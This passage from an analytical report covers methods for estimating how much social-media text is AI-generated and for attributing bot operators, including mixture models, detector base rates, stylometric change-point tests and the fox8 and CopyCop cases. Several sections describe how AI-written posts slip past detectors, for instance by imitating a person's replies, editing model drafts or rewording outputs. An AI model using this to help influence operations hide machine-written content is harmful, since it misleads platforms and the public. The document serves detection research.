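This works only for some accounts. An account opened in 2025 has no old posts, and if an account changed hands, its old posts are by somebody else. The quality of the imitations also depends on how well the analyst guesses the operator's model and instructions. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI messages were harder to detect if the model was given examples of how the person it was imitating usually replied, with the best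 detector's AUC falling from 0.986 to 0.953.

### The mixture model

A detector reduces each post to a yes or a no before the analyst starts counting. A mixture model skips this step and works directly from the words. It treats a collection of text as a blend of two sources: a distribution P, which says how likely each piece of text is when people write, and a distribution Q, which says the same for a language model. If a fraction α comes from the model, the probability of seeing a given sentence x is

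(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable. The analyst finds it by maximizing the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all the sentences.

In a simplified case, the analyst records only whether each sentence contains a word that chatbots overuse. Suppose 2% of human sentences and 20% of AI sentences contain one, as do 74 of the 1,000 sentences in a collection. The expected count would be 38 if α were 10% and 110 if α were 50%. The best fit is 30%, since 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. With a single yes-or-no feature, the mixture model reduces to the correction formula, which also gives (7.4 − 2)/(20 − 2) = 30%.

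In practice, the method uses many words at once. Liang worked mostly with adjectives when estimating how much of the peer review at scientific conferences came from language models. In the reviews for one 2024 conference, "meticulous" was 34.7 times more likely to appear in a sentence than before. Liang estimated P from text written before ChatGPT and Q from text generated by a model. For consumer complaints, for example, a model reduced real complaints to outlines and then expanded the outlines into new complaints. On test mixtures with a known AI share, the estimates for conference reviews were off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

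### Why it suits collections better than accounts

Estimates for a single account are less precise than estimates for a large collection, partly because an account has fewer sentences. An account with 200 posts might have 400 sentences. In the simplified example, an estimate of 30% from 400 sentences has a 95% interval of about 16% to 44%. With 100,000 sentences, the margin of error is less than one percentage point. Using the whole vocabulary narrows both intervals, but the account's interval is still wider.

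The other reason is that P describes an average writer. If a woman uses words like "meticulous" in 5% of her sentences instead of the average 2%, the model will estimate that 17% of her text is AI-written even though she wrote all of it. More posts from her won't correct the error. Across thousands of people, some overuse these words and others avoid them, so the average estimate can be right even when individual estimates are wrong.

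*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the method to single documents, calculating α for every paper and review at several machine learning conferences and labeling a document "LLM-assisted" if α was above 15%. At the latest edition of one conference, that label applied to 3.31% of papers and 26.65% of reviews. Reviewers may well use chatbots more than authors do, but reviews are also much shorter than papers, so their α values are noisier and more likely to exceed 15% by chance. In the simplified example, a text of 20 human-written sentences has a 33% chance of containing at least one marker word, and a single marker word gives an α of 17%.

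Q is also a guess. Holzwarth and colleagues compared two mixture estimates for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. One was 18% and the other 35%, and they attribute the difference to the prompts and models the researchers used to produce AI text. An analyst studying an influence operation would have even less idea what Q should look like.

### Edited text belongs to neither source

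The mixture model assumes that every sentence comes from P or from Q, but many posts come from both a person and a model. Liang tested how this affects α by having a model process scientific abstracts in three ways. Proofreading raised the estimate by about one percentage point, restructuring raised it to around 50%, and fully generated abstracts gave estimates as high as 97%.

An α of 50% has at least two explanations. A man might generate half his posts with a chatbot and type the rest, or he might write every post himself and ask the chatbot to reorganize it. In the second case, his AI share is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether a reorganized post counts as AI text. Someone who has a chatbot proofread every post would have an α close to zero. Liang concludes that α should be read as a lower bound on all kinds of AI assistance.

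The correction formula has the same weakness. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 English texts that people had written together with language models. The open Pangram detector flagged 94.2% of them and Binoculars flagged 34.1%, although their true positive rates on fully generated English text are nearly identical, at 0.720 and 0.727. If we ignore false positives, the formula would estimate the AI share of an account made up entirely of such co-written texts at 131% with Pangram and 47% with Binoculars.

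An estimate above 100% at least tells the analyst that something is wrong with the assumed rates. An estimate of 47% looks perfectly reasonable.

### What the fox8 accounts can test

Testing any of these methods on accounts requires some accounts whose operators used a language model. Much of the research relies on the Fox8-23 dataset from *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023). Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when refusing a request and that careless operators sometimes posted by accident. The search found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, 76 probably belonged to people just sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news, and Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that did so. They added 1,140 human accounts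 from older datasets, with tweets from years before ChatGPT.

Fox8-23 labels accounts but not posts, so it doesn't give the share of each account's posts that were AI-generated, which is the number a study of AI share needs most. Yang and Menczer were confident that the botnet used ChatGPT, but could not guarantee that all its content was AI-generated. About 38% of the bots' tweets were retweets or quotes.

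This matters for interpreting the work of Trokhymovych and colleagues, who built the most realistic training data so far. For real users of Reddit and Telegram, they had one model describe each user's persona from past conversations and another write a reply, about as long as the user's own, in a thread where the user had replied. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and AI messages in 17 languages. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.969 on test messages from the same data. On messages from Fox8-23, their three detectors built on language models had AUCs of about 0.72, and their simplest detector, which relied on linguistic features, had an AUC of 0.60.

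Some of this fall is surely a failure to generalize, but inaccurate labels could also contribute. Suppose ChatGPT wrote only 47% of the fox8 messages and the rest were indistinguishable from human tweets. A detector with a true AUC of 0.969 would then score 0.47 × 0.969 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.72. Without labels for individual posts, nobody can tell whether the detector is poor or some of the botnet's posts were written by hand or by simpler software.

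### What changes with more messages

Trokhymovych and colleagues then averaged the scores of each account's messages. Using these averages, their best detector separated the fox8 bots from the human accounts with an AUC of 0.989. With only 20 messages per account, it still reached about 0.97.

Averaging works because random errors on single messages partly cancel. If the scores of human and AI messages follow bell curves of equal width and the messages are independent, an AUC of 0.72 for one message should rise to 0.995 for 20. The observed AUC for 20 messages is 0.97, which about 10 independent messages would give, and the AUC for all available messages is 0.989, equivalent to about 15. Further messages add little after the first couple of dozen, presumably because an account's messages resemble one another and so tend to be misjudged in similar ways.

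These results are for telling two groups of accounts apart, and a hybrid account would be harder to place. An account with half the AI share of the fox8 bots would have an average score half as far from the human average. Under the same assumptions, the AUC at 20 messages would drop from 0.97 to about 0.83. With 30% of the bots' AI share, it would be about 0.71, no better than judging a single fox8 message.

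Trokhymovych and colleagues also warn that the fox8 bots were relatively easy to spot, because they had revealed themselves, and that the bots date from before AI text reached its current quality.

### TRACE-Bot and the value of a profile

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher scores. The system combines an account's profile, its sequence of tweets, replies and retweets, and its tweets' scores from Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR. It classified 98.46% of accounts correctly on Fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24, a dataset with simulated bots. Both results are for English-language accounts.

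Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The profile data alone matched the full system's 98.46% accuracy on Fox8-23 and exceeded the full system's accuracy on BotSim-24, reaching 99%. Removing the tweet data, which includes the AI-text scores, lowered accuracy on Fox8-23 by 0.43 percentage points, or about two accounts in a test set of 456, and raised it on BotSim-24.

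The profiles are so informative because of how the datasets were assembled. The fox8 bots belong to one botnet, and many of their profiles mention cryptocurrency. The human accounts come from collections made years earlier. Wang and colleagues discuss an example account with the display name "BTC Hope" and a profile full of cryptocurrency hashtags. A system trained on 60% of this botnet can learn to recognize the other 40% without learning anything about language models. Its scores provide little information about a hybrid account with a real owner and a real profile.

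### When hybrid accounts are rare

Even if a detector worked equally well on new accounts, a larger share of its flags would be wrong on a platform where hybrids are rare, because the test sets contain about as many bots as people. Suppose that 2% of accounts are hybrids, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 accounts, it would flag 180 of the 200 hybrids and 490 of the 9,800 others. Only 180 of the 670 flagged accounts, or about 27%, would be hybrids.

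The same arithmetic applies to TRACE-Bot. Its published precision and recall on Fox8-23 imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 of 228 human accounts, a false alarm rate of 1.8%. If it kept that rate on a platform where 2% of accounts were bots of this type, only about 53% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

Yang and Menczer averaged the scores of OpenAI's text detector over each account's tweets and chose a cutoff that gave an F1 score of 0.84 on Fox8-23. When they applied it to 1,986 randomly selected Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 (41%). They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that seemed suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores to texts like "thank you" and "amen".

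Requiring two detectors to agree would help a lot if their false alarms were unrelated. In the example with 2% hybrids, a second detector with the same error rates would keep 162 of the 180 real hybrids and about 25 of the 490 false alarms, so 87% of the remaining accounts would be hybrids. There is some evidence that this can work. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars and the open Pangram detector both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Accounts may differ from pages, though, because a person who has a chatbot correct every post could easily set off both detectors.

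An analyst can estimate how many accounts are hybrids even when hybrids are rare. In the example, the detector flags 6.7% of accounts, and the correction formula gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 2%, which is the true share. A researcher could therefore use the detector to publish a sound estimate for a platform even if most of the accounts it flagged were not hybrids.

### How common AI text is on social media

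The 2% in these examples is an assumption. The published estimates give little basis for a better figure, because most count flagged posts without correcting for errors and their data end in 2024.

*Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of posts flagged as AI text in collections of disinformation and political posts. Among posts that fact-checkers had examined, the share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in 2024. Among posts on X about the US election, it rose from 0.44% in January 2024 to 2.39% in November.

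Macko and colleagues argue that at least 1.7% of the fact-checked posts from 2023 were AI-generated or AI-modified, because at least 93% of the texts their method flagged in benchmark tests were AI text. But AI text made up at least half of those benchmarks. In the benchmark with the lowest precision, the method flagged 69% of AI texts and 4.8% of human ones. If AI text made up 2% of the posts, only 23% of the flagged posts would be AI text at those rates.

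The flags from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, are a better guide to the false positive rate. If all of them were errors, that rate was 0.93%. If it was the same in 2023, the corrected AI share for that year would be between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on which benchmark's true positive rate applies. The corrected share could therefore be close to the published figure or about half of it.

Changes over time are easier to estimate than levels. If the error rates stay the same, subtracting one month's flagged share from another's cancels the false positives, and the change in AI share is the change in flagged share divided by T − F. The true positive rate of Macko and colleagues' method ranged from 0.50 to 0.99 across benchmarks. The 1.95-point rise in the election posts therefore corresponds to a rise in AI share of roughly 2 to 4 points, if the same kinds of people were posting in January and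 November.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) took a stricter approach, applying Fast-DetectGPT to Reddit comments in 51 communities from 2022 to 2024. It excluded comments under 250 tokens, which left about 9 million of 38 million, and counted a comment as AI text only if it scored above 0.99. AI text was marginal overall. In the busiest months it reached 6.33% in a science forum, 7.69% in a men's fashion forum and 8.46% in r/teenagers, but it never exceeded 1.28% in r/politics.

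The strict threshold reduces false positives but also misses more AI text, so the true figures could be higher. But the r/teenagers figure could be too high. La Cava and colleagues describe AI use there as high in every period they analyzed and suggest that teenagers were early adopters. Their data begin in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. A detector that often mistook teenagers' writing for AI text would produce the same pattern.

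The estimates for other kinds of text are much higher and more recent. Visokay and colleagues, who corrected for both kinds of error, estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing by December 2025. Liang's mixture model gave 17.7% for consumer complaints to a US regulator by August 2024. None of these figures applies directly to social media, where posts are shorter and people have less reason to polish them, but they suggest that a figure from 2024 is probably too low for 2026.

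We could know exactly what share of posts is AI-written and still not know how many accounts are hybrids. Suppose that 2% of the posts from 1,000 accounts are AI-written. This could mean that 20 accounts posted nothing but AI text, or that every account had a chatbot write one post in fifty. La Cava and colleagues found that a small fraction of Reddit users often accounted for much of the AI text, which makes the first pattern more likely there, at least among comments long enough for them to test.

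## Using writing style to find when a model took over

An AI share is an average over all of an account's posts, so it doesn't show their order. An account with an AI share of 50% may have alternated between its owner and a model for two years, or the owner may have written everything in the first year and a model everything in the second. In the second case, the writing style should change abruptly when the model takes over. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is mainly used to tell authors apart, but analysts can apply a change-point test to the same measurements to estimate where in a sequence of posts the style shifted.

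### What a style profile counts

Most stylometric features are simple counts. In *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023) counted words, sentences, paragraphs and punctuation marks, calculated averages such as words per sentence, and scored each text for readability and variety of vocabulary. Variety is usually measured with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Links and mentions of other users can also help. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that Chong and colleagues found fewer of both in AI-generated tweets than in human ones.

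Authorship studies also rely on function words such as "the" and "but", which people use whatever their subject. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, trained classifiers to tell product reviews by 100 people from reviews by six language models. Many of the words that mattered most were function words, including "The", "I've", "it's" and "don't". Several of the contractions appear twice in the published ranking, probably because the software treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, an account's profile could change when its owner switches to a phone that types the other kind of apostrophe.

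A single short post gives little evidence about style. The woman's bus post and the version that a chatbot polished for her each have 40 words in four sentences. The type-token ratio is 36/40 = 0.90 for her post and 35/40 = 0.88 for the polished one. The clearest difference in the counts is that the chatbot added two commas.

Analysts can reduce this noise by calculating each feature over a window of consecutive posts. Kumarage and colleagues' best classifier, which combined style features with a language model, correctly classified 87.5% of single tweets and 99.2% of batches of 20. However, larger windows make it harder to date a takeover precisely. If a model took over halfway through a window of 100 posts, that window's average would mix the two authors' styles and match neither.

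### A shift across ten windows

Suppose an account has 200 posts, divided into ten windows of 20, and an analyst counts the commas per 100 words in each window.

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas per 100 words | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The rate seems to jump after window 6. A common way to check is the CUSUM statistic, which compares the averages on either side of each possible split. For a split after window t of n, it is

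C(t) = √(t(n − t)/n) × |mean of windows 1 to t − mean of windows t + 1 to n|.

The square root gives less weight to splits near the ends, where one of the averages comes from very few windows. Splitting after window 6 gives averages of 2.0 and 3.4, so C = √(6 × 4/10) × 1.4 = 2.17. Splitting one window earlier gives C = 1.71, and one window later gives C = 1.74.

Some split always has the highest value, so the analyst must check how often chance alone would produce a value as high as 2.17. If the style never changed, the ten values were equally likely to come in any order, and C would reach 2.17 only if the four highest all came first or all came last. That happens for 2 of the 210 possible sets of positions, or about 1% of the time.

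A change point that is significant at the 1% level is good evidence if the analyst chose the feature and the account in advance. Testing 20 independent features on an account at this level gives an 18% chance of at least one false change point.

### StyloCPA, an early test on Twitter timelines

Kumarage and colleagues built their system, StyloCPA, for a case in which someone hijacks a credible account and has a model write its tweets. It has four steps:

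1. Calculate every feature for each tweet, which gives one series of numbers per feature.
2. Run an algorithm called PELT on each series. PELT looks for the splits that most reduce the variation within segments, and charges a penalty for every split.
3. Report a change of author if at least 15% of the features have a change point.
4. Place the change at the tweet on which most of those features agree.

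In the comma example, splitting after window 6 cuts the sum of squared deviations from 5.12 to 0.42. PELT would therefore accept the split if the penalty were below the difference, 4.70, which is the square of the CUSUM value.

The researchers tested StyloCPA on 250 artificial timelines of 25 tweets each, in which the position of the switch was known. Every timeline began with human tweets about vaccines, climate change or Covid-19 and ended with 1 to 24 AI tweets on the same subject. The AI tweets came from three sizes of GPT-2 and from GPT-Neo, all very weak by today's standards. StyloCPA found the exact position of the switch in 82.2% of timelines and came within two tweets of it in 89.2%. A random guess would be exactly right about 4% of the time.

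Finding the switch in a real account would be harder. The researchers assumed one switch per timeline, always from human to AI, and kept the subject the same before and after it. They report that topic made little difference, but they compared timelines about different subjects and did not test any whose subject changed partway through.

The 15% threshold is also easy to reach. The published list has about 13 features if the frequencies of particular punctuation marks count as one, so two features would be enough. In a one-paragraph tweet, the word count and the average number of words per paragraph are the same, so an owner who started writing longer tweets could trigger the alarm.

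For comparison, Kumarage and colleagues ran two programs that other researchers had developed to find where the author changes in a shared document. The better one located the switch to AI exactly in 76.1% of timelines. Methods for finding a second human author and methods for finding a machine apparently respond to much the same signal, so a change in style doesn't show whether the new author is a human or a model.

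### Finding the switch from detector scores

In *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the CUSUM test to single documents by scoring every sentence with an AI-text detector and searching for change points in the scores. Unlike a higher comma rate, a higher detector score suggests that a model wrote the text, so the method can also label the higher-scoring side as probably the model's. To use the method on an account, an analyst would score posts instead of sentences.

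Their main refinement was to give long sentences more weight, because detectors judge them more reliably. Weighting by the square of the length, which counts a 30-word sentence nine times as much as a 10-word one, worked best in their tests. This made little difference in the main experiment, but it helped more as the units varied more in length. It should therefore suit accounts that mix long posts with replies like "thank you".

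In that experiment, models including GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 rewrote part of each human document, leaving a single boundary at a random place. Classifying every sentence separately produced about 12 false boundaries per story, compared with 2.6 for the weighted method. The weighted method found an average of 2.7 boundaries too few on a collection of texts that people had actually written with a model's help.

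Li and colleagues also derived a condition under which change-point detection is reliable. In its simplest form, it is

(μₘ − μₕ)² × Δ ≥ c σ² log(N/δ),

where μₘ and μₕ are the average scores of AI and human sentences, Δ is the number of sentences in the shortest segment, σ² is the variance of the noisiest score, N is the number of sentences, δ is the accepted chance of failure and c is a constant. Because the gap between the averages is squared, an operator who edits a model's drafts enough to halve the gap makes the test need segments four times as long. The uncertainty about the position of the switch also grows fourfold. Collecting more posts from long before or after the switch does almost nothing to narrow it.

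Scores also fluctuate among sentences by the same author. To avoid mistaking these fluctuations for boundaries, *LA-CPD* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared up to six sentences on each side of a possible boundary. On documents with passages by GPT-5.5, the program labeled 79.6% of sentences correctly, compared with 74.7% for a version of Li and colleagues' method. Giving the program the true number of boundaries raised its accuracy to 86.6%, but an analyst rarely knows how often an account changed writers. The program also attributed about 9% of the sentences to a model in documents written entirely by people.

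### Why steady mixing leaves no change point

Li and colleagues' guarantees assume that every segment is entirely human or entirely AI. In many hybrid accounts, each post mixes the two. Suppose a man uses 2.0 commas per 100 words and his chatbot uses 4.8. If the chatbot writes half the words in every post, the account will average 3.4 commas per 100 words in all ten windows. The CUSUM will contain only noise, although the chatbot has written half the text from the start. The same happens if he and the chatbot write alternate posts, because every window of 20 then has ten of each.

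A change-point test detects only changes in the mixture. If *a* is the model's share of the words, the average is (1 − *a*) × 2.0 + *a* × 4.8. Moving from no AI text to half, or from half to all, shifts the average by 1.4 commas, so the size of a shift doesn't show how much AI text there was before or after it. An account that has used a model since its first post has no human period to compare with, so an analyst must estimate its AI share in other ways.

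### Four explanations for the same shift

The jump from 2.0 to 3.4 commas has at least four possible causes. The table lists evidence that would fit each one.

| What happened after window 6 | Why the comma rate rose | Other evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| A model took over the writing | It uses more commas than the owner | Detector scores rise and spelling mistakes vanish at the same point |
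| The owner sold the account | The buyer uses more commas | Login locations, contacts or active hours change too |
| A second person joined | The newcomer's posts raise the average | Posts within one window fall into two distinct styles |
| The owner changed topic or habits | A new subject calls for longer sentences, or a new keyboard corrects punctuation | The old style returns when the old topic does |

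More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, someone who buys an account might have a model write its posts, and then the style, contacts and detector scores would all change together.

The window's average can be the same whether a second person shares the account or a single new writer takes it over. If a newcomer who uses 5.5 commas per 100 words writes 40% of the posts, and the owner writes the rest at 2.0, the average is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 3.4. A single new writer with a rate of 3.4 would give the same average. The spread would differ, because the first window contains two groups of posts and the second contains one. But in 40-word posts, a rate of 2.0 means less than one comma per post, so the analyst would need features that vary less by chance to detect this.

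### Checking whether an account has several writers

Authorship verification estimates whether the same person wrote two texts. Gupta and Ishihara tested it on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. They used a neural network trained on Reddit posts to turn each review into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between lists. The distances distinguished pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people with an AUC of 0.96. Each person's reviews were about different kinds of products, so the method can work despite some changes of topic.

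The reviews were about 700 words long, as much text as 17 or 18 posts of 40 words, so an analyst would have to pool posts before comparing them. Pooling consecutive posts works badly if two people take turns posting. Grouping posts by time of day or by device might separate the writers better, but only if they keep different hours or use different devices, and the public usually can't see which device was used.

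Errors also add up when many pairs of windows are compared. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) reports verification models that were right about 88% to 91% of the time on human-written texts averaging over 300 words (emails, news articles, blogs and Reddit posts). Ten windows form 45 pairs, so if a verifier wrongly reports different authors for 10% of same-author pairs, an account with one writer would produce about 4.5 false reports. One mismatched pair is therefore very weak evidence of a second writer, but a consistent division of the windows into two groups would be harder to explain by chance. Even then, the second writer could be either a person or a model.

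### Ordinary writers' styles have shifted too

All these comparisons treat an account's old posts as a stable baseline. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, followed 2,100 people on the chat platform Discord from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until as late as December 2024. They measured how predictable each text was to a language model trained only on text from before 2022 and to a newer one, Llama-3-8B. If a text is easy for the newer model to predict but hard for the older one, its style probably resembles writing from the chatbot era.

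Of the 2,100 people, 370 (18%) moved toward this style and 442 (21%) moved away from it or kept their earlier habits. Another 866 (41%) changed only moderately but wrote more about AI. The remaining 422 fit none of these groups. On average, the measure rose 23% on Discord by mid-2023 and then fell 18% from its peak, which would put it almost back where it started (1.23 × 0.82 = 1.01). Computer science papers showed a smaller rise and fall.

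Doshi and Li interpret the fall as people avoiding a style that had become associated with AI, but they did not ask the writers. Some who moved toward the chatbot style may have used a chatbot, while others may have picked up its phrases from what they read. The study covers only English. A clustering algorithm produced the three groups, so they may not correspond to deliberate choices.

A person's style can drift toward AI writing without anyone taking over the account, which is the main lesson for anyone using old posts as a baseline. If a man's comma rate rises steadily by 0.2 per window, from 2.0 to 3.8 over ten windows, the CUSUM peaks after window 5, although the rate rose no faster there than elsewhere. The shuffling test gives this peak a probability of 0.8%, slightly stronger evidence of a "change" than the abrupt jump produced. The test can show that the order of the windows matters,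 but not that the shift was sudden.

A partial remedy is to run the same test on similar accounts over the same months. If 9 of 50 such accounts shifted by at least 1.4 commas, a shift of that size is common and needs no special explanation. The comparison accounts should post in the same language and about the same subjects, though some may be hybrid accounts themselves.

### How consistent are AI personas?

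Unusually consistent style could be a sign of automation, even without a change point, if models vary their style less than people do. The evidence for this is mixed. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compares agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, with people on Reddit. Post length varied 36% less within an agent's output than within a person's, and sentence length varied 30% less. But the average coefficient of variation across all measured features was almost the same, 0.85 for agents and 0.88 for people.

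A classifier choosing among 50 authors picked the right one 89.6% of the time for agents on Moltbook, compared with 45.8% on Reddit. The agents may have been easier to recognize because some have very distinctive habits, rather than because each agent's writing varies little. Some owners may also have written their agents' posts themselves.

Olejnik had four small models write 11,520 replies as eight political personas. One of the models also scored how well every reply, including its own, fitted the persona's ideology. The scores' coefficient of variation had a median of 0.058 across the personas and ranged from 0.035 to 0.228. Olejnik suggests that such consistency could help reveal automation, but reports no scores for human writers, and people with firm political views might be just as consistent. The scores also measure ideology more than style.

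Models seem to have default habits, which Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call "style inertia" in *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*. But *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that models can also adopt many personas with different styles.

Researchers can also compare an agent's style with its owner's. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) matches 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts. The agents used "I" and similar pronouns 35.4 times per 1,000 words, compared with 26.2 for the owners, and their median post was 471 characters, compared with 106. If an agent took over its owner's Twitter account, the account's pronoun rate or post length might change. At least some of the difference in length comes from the sites, though, because Twitter encourages short posts and Moltbook is a forum.

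### How well models imitate a particular writer

A model that copied the owner's style perfectly would leave no break. Wang and colleagues tested how well models could copy the styles of 400 ordinary writers. They gave the models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then asked for a new version of the text. A verification model judged whether the new version and the original had the same author. The table gives the rates at which it accepted GPT-4o's versions as the same author's, with and without the writing samples.

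| Type of text | Accepted as the same author, five samples | Accepted as the same author, no samples |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 96% | 85% |
| News articles | 95% | 93% |
| Reddit posts | 64% | 57% |
| Blog posts | 19% | 8% |

Most of GPT-4o's versions of news and emails passed even when it had seen no samples, so the high rates there don't show that it had learned anyone's style. The verifier was probably responding to the content and format that the two texts shared. Samples helped more with emails and blogs, but going from two to ten made little difference. Reddit posts are the closest to social media, and more than a third of those imitations failed.

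Gupta and Ishihara made the task harder by asking models to imitate a person's style in a review of a different kind of product. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles and gave each of six models three reviews by one person at a time. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from those reviews was typical of reviews by the same author. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never succeeded.

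Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With the simpler prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, whereas the reviewers' own reviews had 58 such matches with one another. Copying on this scale would be easy to find on an account with a public history.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports a similar failure for GPT-4o. But Gupta and Ishihara also cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues, in which more elaborate attacks with open models fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time. All the models in these studies are older than the best ones available in late 2026. Short posts also give a verifier less text to analyze than 700-word reviews, so an imitation that fails on a review might pass on a post. A visible break in style is therefore better evidence that the writing process changed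 than a consistent style is evidence that the owner still writes the posts.

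## Identifying the operator behind hybrid accounts

A break in style can show that an account has a new writer, but not who the writer is. Someone investigating a hybrid account has to find out whether the operator used a language model, which model it was, and who the operator is. Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next. Many operators use the same public models, so proof that ChatGPT wrote a post would not distinguish between the Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations that have used it. One operator can also use several models. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement, for example, had ChatGPT polish reports that mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models.

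Knowing for certain which model an account uses narrows the list of possible operators only modestly. Suppose an analyst has ten equally likely suspects and knows that only four of them use Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Proving that Llama 3 generated the posts raises the probability for each of those four from 10% to 25%.

### Recognizing a model and its instructions

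White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tested how much an investigator can learn about an automated account by chatting with it. They built test agents from six models and 40 system prompts, which are an operator's standing instructions to a model, hidden from the other party. After a few turns of ordinary conversation, a classifier identified the right model 98% of the time. It could choose only among those six, so it would have misidentified any other model.

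The system prompt is more useful for identifying the operator, because operators usually write their own. White and colleagues trained a program to judge whether two conversations came from the same model with the same prompt, and tested it on prompts it had never seen. Its AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50 from each. When another model reworded every reply, the AUC with one conversation from each agent fell by 0.10.

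The program's error rates are too high for searching a large set of accounts. With 50 conversations per agent, it recognized 76.1% of matching pairs at a setting that wrongly matched 7.3% of non-matching pairs. A set of 100 accounts contains 4,950 pairs. If ten of the accounts share one operator's prompt and the other 90 each have their own, the program would find about 34 of the 45 true links and report about 358 false ones.

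White and colleagues also used 471 pairs of real conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers. The AUC was 0.81 after they removed messages that scammers repeated across conversations (their introduction gives 0.87). Both conversations in a matching pair came from the same scammer account, so the test doesn't show whether the program can link two accounts run by the same gang.

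A platform may still be able to study the actions of accounts that never answer strangers. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports using browser agents' on-page actions to identify which of 14 models was in control, with a macro-F1 of up to 96%. Kang and colleagues distinguished six agent systems, three of which ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. A platform might therefore recognize both the model and the software around it without knowing who installed them.

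### The three questions in the CopyCop case

CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news websites rather than social media accounts, but researchers have worked on all three questions for it. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,646 French articles, published by 84 of its sites between December 2024 and December 2025, with 2,385 articles by journalists from 12 French sources.

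The best evidence that CopyCop used a language model is model output accidentally left in its articles. Icard and colleagues used another model to search for such leaks, and it flagged 238 articles (9%) on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained comments about the model's task. Another 81, mostly on one site, contained a claim to a role, such as an expert with 30 years of experience. The remaining 42 contained stray English.

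One article ended with the model's checklist of how it had followed ten instructions. The instructions included rewriting a source article in French, leaving out other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. A person had set the political line, and the model had done the rewriting. An editor who read the article would probably have deleted the checklist, so its presence is also rare public evidence that nobody read the draft before publication.

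The flagged total is approximate because Icard and colleagues did not check the model that did the search against human labels. Some of the stray English may not be a leak. One of their examples, an invitation to subscribe and receive the latest posts by email, is a standard line in website newsletter forms.

The rest of the evidence is less specific to language models. Nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. But people can also recycle text by hand, as the International Burke Institute's copied articles show. CopyCop's articles quoted sources about a third as often as the newspapers did, which fits the instruction not to mention other media. Human propagandists also tend to cite few sources, though, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections differ in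 purpose as well as authorship.

To find out which model CopyCop used, they relied on a tendency of language models to change AI-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. They measured the similarity between each article and its rewritten version as

1 − (character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

Rewriting a 2,000-character article with 300 edits and no change in length gives a similarity of 0.85. The security company Recorded Future had suspected Llama 3 models, so Icard and colleagues had three of them and four other models rewrite every article using seven different prompts.

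All three Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles, as expected if the network used Llama 3. So did Mistral and the Mistral-based Zephyr, which nobody had connected to the network. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more. Icard and colleagues take this as support for Llama 3 and a sign that Mistral models may also have been involved. The support for Llama 3 is weak, because the gap was largest for Mistral, which nobody had suspected. The test also can't identify a model outside the seven tested, and adding each new candidate takes an average of 95.5 hours of GPU time.

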